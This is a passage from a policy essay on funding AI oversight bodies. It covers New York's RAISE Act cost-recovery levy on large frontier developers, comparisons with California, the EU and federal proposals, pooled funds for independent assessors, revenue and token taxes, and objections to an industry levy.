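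The rulings also leave the director to judge how much is "reasonably necessary". In January 2018 an earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for the next quarter because the Bureau's reserve of $177 million would cover the $145 million it expected to spend. The request was probably lawful, and a director who wanted to shrink the Bureau could do so by requesting little each quarter. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president can dismiss the director at will, so a president who wants low requests can appoint someone who will make them.

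Even a fully funded agency can stop inspecting companies. The administration tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the Bureau's staff, until an appeals court upheld Jackson's injunction in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Judges are usually reluctant, though, to tell a regulator which companies to investigate.

An AI oversight law could remove one of these weaknesses by making the transfer automatic. The treasury would pay the overseer an amount set by a formula on a fixed date each year, without a request. A minister could still try to withhold the payment, but a court could order payment of a known amount more easily than it could review a director's judgment about what was necessary. But the formula would have to be right, because a director could no longer adjust the amount when costs changed.

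## Laws and proposals for funding AI oversight

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest frontier developers to pay a levy that covers the whole cost of administering the law. California and the European Union pay for similar work out of general budgets. Some of the best-known proposals for taxing AI would spend the money on something other than oversight.

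### New York's assessment

A company has to pay if it is a "large frontier developer". This means it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk), and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Section 1428 directs the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to charge these companies "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

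The money pays for the department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which opened registration for developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office will review reports of serious incidents, which developers must send within 72 hours, and read developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. From 2028 it will also report to the governor and legislature every year. The law doesn't require the office to test models, so it should cost far less than the British institute.

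The law contains no formula for the shares, no cap on the total and no budget for the office. But the department has written a formula for another young industry, the cryptocurrency firms it licenses. According to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*, each firm pays an amount based on its size, measured by the value of its transactions and of the assets it holds for customers, plus an equal share of the remaining cost.

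If DIGIT employed 30 people at $250,000 each, the total cost would be $7.5 million, or $750,000 per developer if ten developers split it equally. Under the department's crypto formula, $4.5 million would depend on size and $3 million would be split equally. Every developer would then owe at least $300,000, and one responsible for a third of the size-based part would owe $1.8 million. Even for a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, an equal share would be only 0.15 percent of revenue.

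The department's billing schedule for crypto firms would suit an office whose costs grow quickly, because it avoids the shortfall that comes from billing for last year's costs. Dodd Frank Update reports that each firm gets four quarterly bills based on estimates and a fifth that adjusts the total to the year's actual expenses.

The RAISE Act also lets the department charge for more than the crypto rule does. Crypto firms pay only for expenses "solely attributable" to regulating them (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*), while AI developers also pay indirect costs, which could include a share of the department's rent, lawyers and senior management. This protects the office's support staff, but it could also tempt the department to shift general overhead onto a few rich companies without a budget vote.

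New York has diverted 911 fees for years, so developers may reasonably wonder where their money will go. An assessment that matches actual expenses should leave no surplus to divert. But New York's constitution requires an appropriation before money can leave a state fund, so legislators still decide how much the office may spend. They have little financial reason to cut its budget, because the savings would go to developers rather than taxpayers.

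Enforcement may depend on a different budget. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The assessment covers the cost of "administering" developers' obligations, and it is unclear whether that includes taking them to court. If it doesn't, taxpayers will pay for the lawyers who enforce the law, even though developers fund the office that collects their reports.

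The office's duties may soon grow. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue, so it would include well-funded laboratories that haven't released a product. If legislators left section 1428 in place, DIGIT's charges could rise with its new duties without a separate tax vote.

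### What a federal override would do

The assessment recovers the cost of administering the RAISE Act's obligations, so a federal law that overrode all of those obligations would leave DIGIT with no costs to recover, even if the law never mentioned the assessment. If Congress replaced only the reporting rules, DIGIT would keep billing for its other work. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, as long as developers send it copies of their reports.

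The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York and California laws possible prime targets of a Trump executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to block the laws.

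OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) praises the RAISE Act as part of an emerging consensus. It asks Congress to write similar rules into federal law, override state laws on the same risks, and authorize and fund the US center, but it doesn't propose an industry fee. If Congress followed this advice, a yearly appropriation would replace the only levy that New York has enacted for this work.

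OpenAI also proposes that the center evaluate the most capable models before release, by a deadline set in law. If the center missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The rule's effect would therefore depend on the center's budget. If developers finished twelve models in a year and the center had enough staff to evaluate only eight, the other four could legally be released without its evaluation. By contrast, a drug company can't sell a new drug just because the FDA misses its review goal.

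### Laws and bills that leave the cost elsewhere

California considered charging developers before New York did. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The law California passed a year later, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but has no levy like New York's. New York's legislators copied much of SB 53 into the RAISE Act when they amended it in March 2026, so the levy is one of the clearest differences between the two laws.

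Illinois has another way of making companies pay for checks on them. It will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which surveys American laws on private bodies that check AI systems. The auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. That probably bars them from owning shares in those companies, but if the developer also hires and pays the auditor, the auditor is not very independent.

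Two federal proposals also rely on private assessors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. The discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the US center license the assessors instead. The survey by Kalkar and colleagues lists no levy among either proposal's main provisions. Licensing costs less than testing, but a licensing office still has to check the assessors' work, and without a fee, appropriations would pay for that.

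The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no supervisory fee for model developers. The EU can fine developers and charge national governments for advice from a panel of scientific experts, but the EU budget funds the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI must therefore pay a fee under the Digital Services Act for the supervision of ChatGPT as an online service, while taxpayers fund the supervision of the model behind it. The Commission could have proposed a similar fee in the AI Act, and the lawsuits over the Digital Services Act fee may make it reluctant to propose one now.

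### Revenue as a levy base

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A 0.1 percent levy on that quarter's revenue would have raised $17 million, more than the US center's $10 million for the whole year. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, just inside the $67–155 million that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for running a full-sized American center. One company could therefore pay for a national testing body at a rate its customers would hardly notice.

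A levy on revenue is hard to set because revenue can change so fast. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the same levy would have raised only $1.4 million. Revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, while the high estimate for growth in testing costs was 64 percent. A rate that exactly covered an overseer's costs in the autumn of 2025 would have raised more than seven times what the overseer needed a year later. A finance minister may be tempted to take a surplus that large for other spending, as Britain's did in 1926 with money raised from motorists.

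Developers that lose money would not pay a levy on profit, just as the European fee's profit cap exempts them now. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in one quarter, after an operating profit in the quarter before.

The levy also needs a careful definition of revenue, because some developers sell more than AI. Suppose one company earns $50 billion, all from AI, and another earns $400 billion, of which $20 billion comes from AI. If the levy counts all revenue, the second company pays 89 percent of the total. If it counts only AI revenue, the second company pays 29 percent and has an incentive to classify its AI revenue as something else. To limit this, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses separate reporting of AI profits and a rule that companies keep their AI work in its own subsidiary. Both could be adapted to revenue.

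A law could avoid much of the trouble by using cost recovery, with revenue used only to set each developer's share of the bill. Raising $10 million a year from Anthropic alone would have taken about 0.18 percent of its revenue at the pace of late 2025, but only about 0.015 percent at the pace of late 2026. New York's assessment could work this way if the department chooses to calculate shares by revenue.

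### Pooled funds for private assessors

Private assessors do much of the testing outside government, and developers pay for some of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. It warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may approve whatever they see.

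Their alternatives are payment by insurers, regulator-run pools, or large business customers in sensitive sectors, or through an industry-wide levy. They note that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. At an assumed $400,000 a person, the $68 million from the Anthropic example would pay for 170 people. They don't yet endorse any of the alternatives because there is little evidence on how well each works.

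Insurers have a financial reason to fund AI oversight, because they lose their own money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's loss from a disaster is capped at the policy's limit or the insurer's capital, whichever is less. Insurers would therefore have good reason to fund tests of whether an AI system gives faulty medical advice, but much less reason to fund tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons.

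A pooled fund lets companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that leading companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimated this at about $10–50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

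Capital spending was chosen as the base for contributions because it grows with the industry, but it is an awkward one. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has far less capital spending than one that builds its own data centers, even if both train models of the same size. The cloud company records the spending on those chips, and it may not consider itself a developer. Companies also choose when to build, so contributions could halve in a year when the testing workload stayed the same.

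The larger problem is that contributions would be voluntary. A voluntary pool already exists, the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, reports in *AI Safety Fund* that the pool holds more than $10 million in total and closed its most recent call for proposals in January 2025. The plan by Koivula and Tlaie would need at least that much from each company, probably every year. Nothing about the existing fund suggests that companies would volunteer that much.

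Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, with drug-review fees and the fees behind the American audit regulator as models. A law would require companies to pay in advance into a single fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how complex their models are and how much work they create for assessors. An administrator independent of both the companies and the assessors would then run each assessment:

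1. Qualified assessors bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and how.
2. A committee with fixed terms checks the bids for competence, security and conflicts of interest, and compares prices only among those that pass.
3. The company can object to an assessor with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but can't pick another.
4. The administrator pays as the assessor completes agreed stages of work, whatever the findings.

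The fund would also keep a protected reserve for incidents and repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could block. This is the most detailed of the proposals, and it deals well with the risk that companies shop for a friendly auditor. Assessors would still need the companies' cooperation to access their systems, and the plan relies on a separate arbitration body to settle disputes over access.

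It offers weaker protection from politicians. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission used the same power to cut the audit regulator's budget for 2026. An AI law that copied the arrangement could limit the damage by letting the public body reject a budget only for stated reasons. It could also keep the previous year's budget in place, adjusted for costs, until the two sides agreed.

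*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a government regulator with much stronger powers, funded by fees. The proposal would turn the US center's predecessor into an independent agency that licenses the training of models above 10^25 operations, the operation of large computing clusters, and applications built on licensed models. The brief has only one sentence on fees, which cites the FDA. But licensing would give AI developers the same reason to support their fees that drug companies have, since they couldn't operate without the regulator's approval. Charging cloud companies and application developers too would spread the cost over many more payers.

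### Taxes and wealth funds

A tax is in some respects easier to collect than a new fee, because governments already have the staff, records and audit powers. Faivre and Cen write that an AI tax could discourage harm, share AI's gains and pay for oversight. To pay for oversight, they suggest taxing the activities that require it, such as frontier training or high-risk uses, at a rate just high enough to cover the cost. They note that Congress could pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Congress used reconciliation in 2025 to lower the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, and a later Congress could cut an AI tax the same way.

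The closest precedent for these laws and proposals is the FDA's regulation of tobacco, which is funded by fees from tobacco companies. It resembles AI oversight more than drug review does, since cigarette makers mostly don't want the service they pay for. The fee has lasted, but Congress set the total at $712 million a year from fiscal 2019 without adjusting it for inflation, and left makers of e-cigarettes, the industry's fastest-changing product, out of the formula.

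The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed a token tax. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly price their services by the token. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the proposal as a tax on AI-generated tokens sold to users. It puts OpenAI's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day, averaging 750 tokens per prompt and answer combined. At ten cents per million tokens, that traffic would yield about $68 million a year, the same as the 0.1 percent levy on Anthropic. The real yield would be lower, because the tax would apply only to answers and many users pay nothing.

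Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments will raise revenue if AI erodes taxes on wages, so the money would not go to testers unless a law earmarked it. A tax on token sales also fits oversight poorly. A developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only inside the company would pay no token tax, although New York's office has to monitor internal use.

Two senators have proposed funds with broader purposes than oversight. Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would start a publicly owned investment fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Both aim to spread AI's gains or compensate for its harms, and Faivre and Cen don't list oversight among the uses of either.

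A small part of a wealth fund could still pay for testing. If the government took 0.2 percent of the stock of a company worth $1 trillion, it would have $2 billion in shares, and spending 4 percent of that each year would provide $80 million. The government would have to sell the shares first to avoid a conflict of interest. Testing would also have to compete with every other use of the fund, as Alaska's university did with the Permanent Fund dividend.

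| Plan | Base | Payer | Collector | Protection | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's assessment | Cost of the office | Large frontier developers | State financial regulator | Compulsory, but legislators vote the spending | Oversight |
| Pooled verification fund | Expected assessment work | Developers, later also companies that use AI | Independent administrator | Compulsory, with a reserve, but a public body approves the budget | Oversight |
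| AI Assessment Fund | 0.05 percent of AI capital spending | Leading AI companies | Independent nonprofit | Voluntary | Oversight |
| ControlAI's regulator | Fees from licensed firms | Developers and cloud companies | New federal agency | Firms need a license to operate | Oversight |
| OpenAI's plan for the US center | General taxes | Taxpayers | Treasury | Yearly vote | Oversight |
| Token tax | AI-generated tokens sold | AI companies or their customers | Tax authority | None without an earmark | General revenue |
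| Sanders fund | One-time tax in company stock | Large AI companies | Federal government | Separate fund | Public ownership of AI wealth |
| Kelly fund | Company contributions | Technology firms | Federal fund | Separate fund | Workers, infrastructure and environment |

### Objections to an AI levy

New York's thresholds probably catch around ten companies, so few would share the bill. If all ten paid equally and one left, the others' bills would rise by a tolerable 11 percent, but if payments were unequal and the largest payer left, the rise would be much steeper. The best remedy is to charge more kinds of companies over time. Kalkar and colleagues would eventually charge companies that build AI into their own products and services, and ControlAI would license cloud companies. Until then, a flat charge in each bill, as in New York's crypto formula, would keep the largest company from paying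 nearly everything.

**Volatile revenue.** Under cost recovery, swings in AI revenue don't affect the overseer's budget, but they do change each company's share of it. A developer with $1.4 billion in revenue whose only rival has $10 billion would pay 12 percent of the bill. If its revenue rose to $17 billion while the rival's doubled, it would pay 46 percent. Companies may complain about such jumps, but the bill would still be tiny next to $17 billion in revenue.

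**Relocation.** Whether companies can avoid a charge by moving depends on what the charge applies to. Bornstein and Bedi object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers partly because companies would build elsewhere, since a data center can serve customers from another state. New York's levy applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in New York, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still owe it unless it also gave up its New York customers. Doing so would save the company less than the pay of a few engineers.

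This reply works less well for foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download. They may have no office, staff or bank account in New York, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York could end up billing American companies for oversight work that foreign models also create. A federal levy would have the same gap, but the federal government would have more ways to close it, such as barring its contractors from using models whose developers haven't paid.

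Companies that pay for oversight will try to shape it. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates, and they expect AI companies to seek narrow bases, exemptions and convenient ways of measuring. But removing the levy would not end the lobbying, since OpenAI is trying to shape the US center's powers and deadlines without paying it a fee.

A law can keep the fee out of negotiations like those the FDA holds with drug companies every five years. New York's assessment has no expiry date, and the law gives developers no formal role in setting it. They can still try to influence the formula whenever the department writes or revises the rule, and if the formula based their shares on examiners' hours, they would have a reason to ask for fewer examinations.
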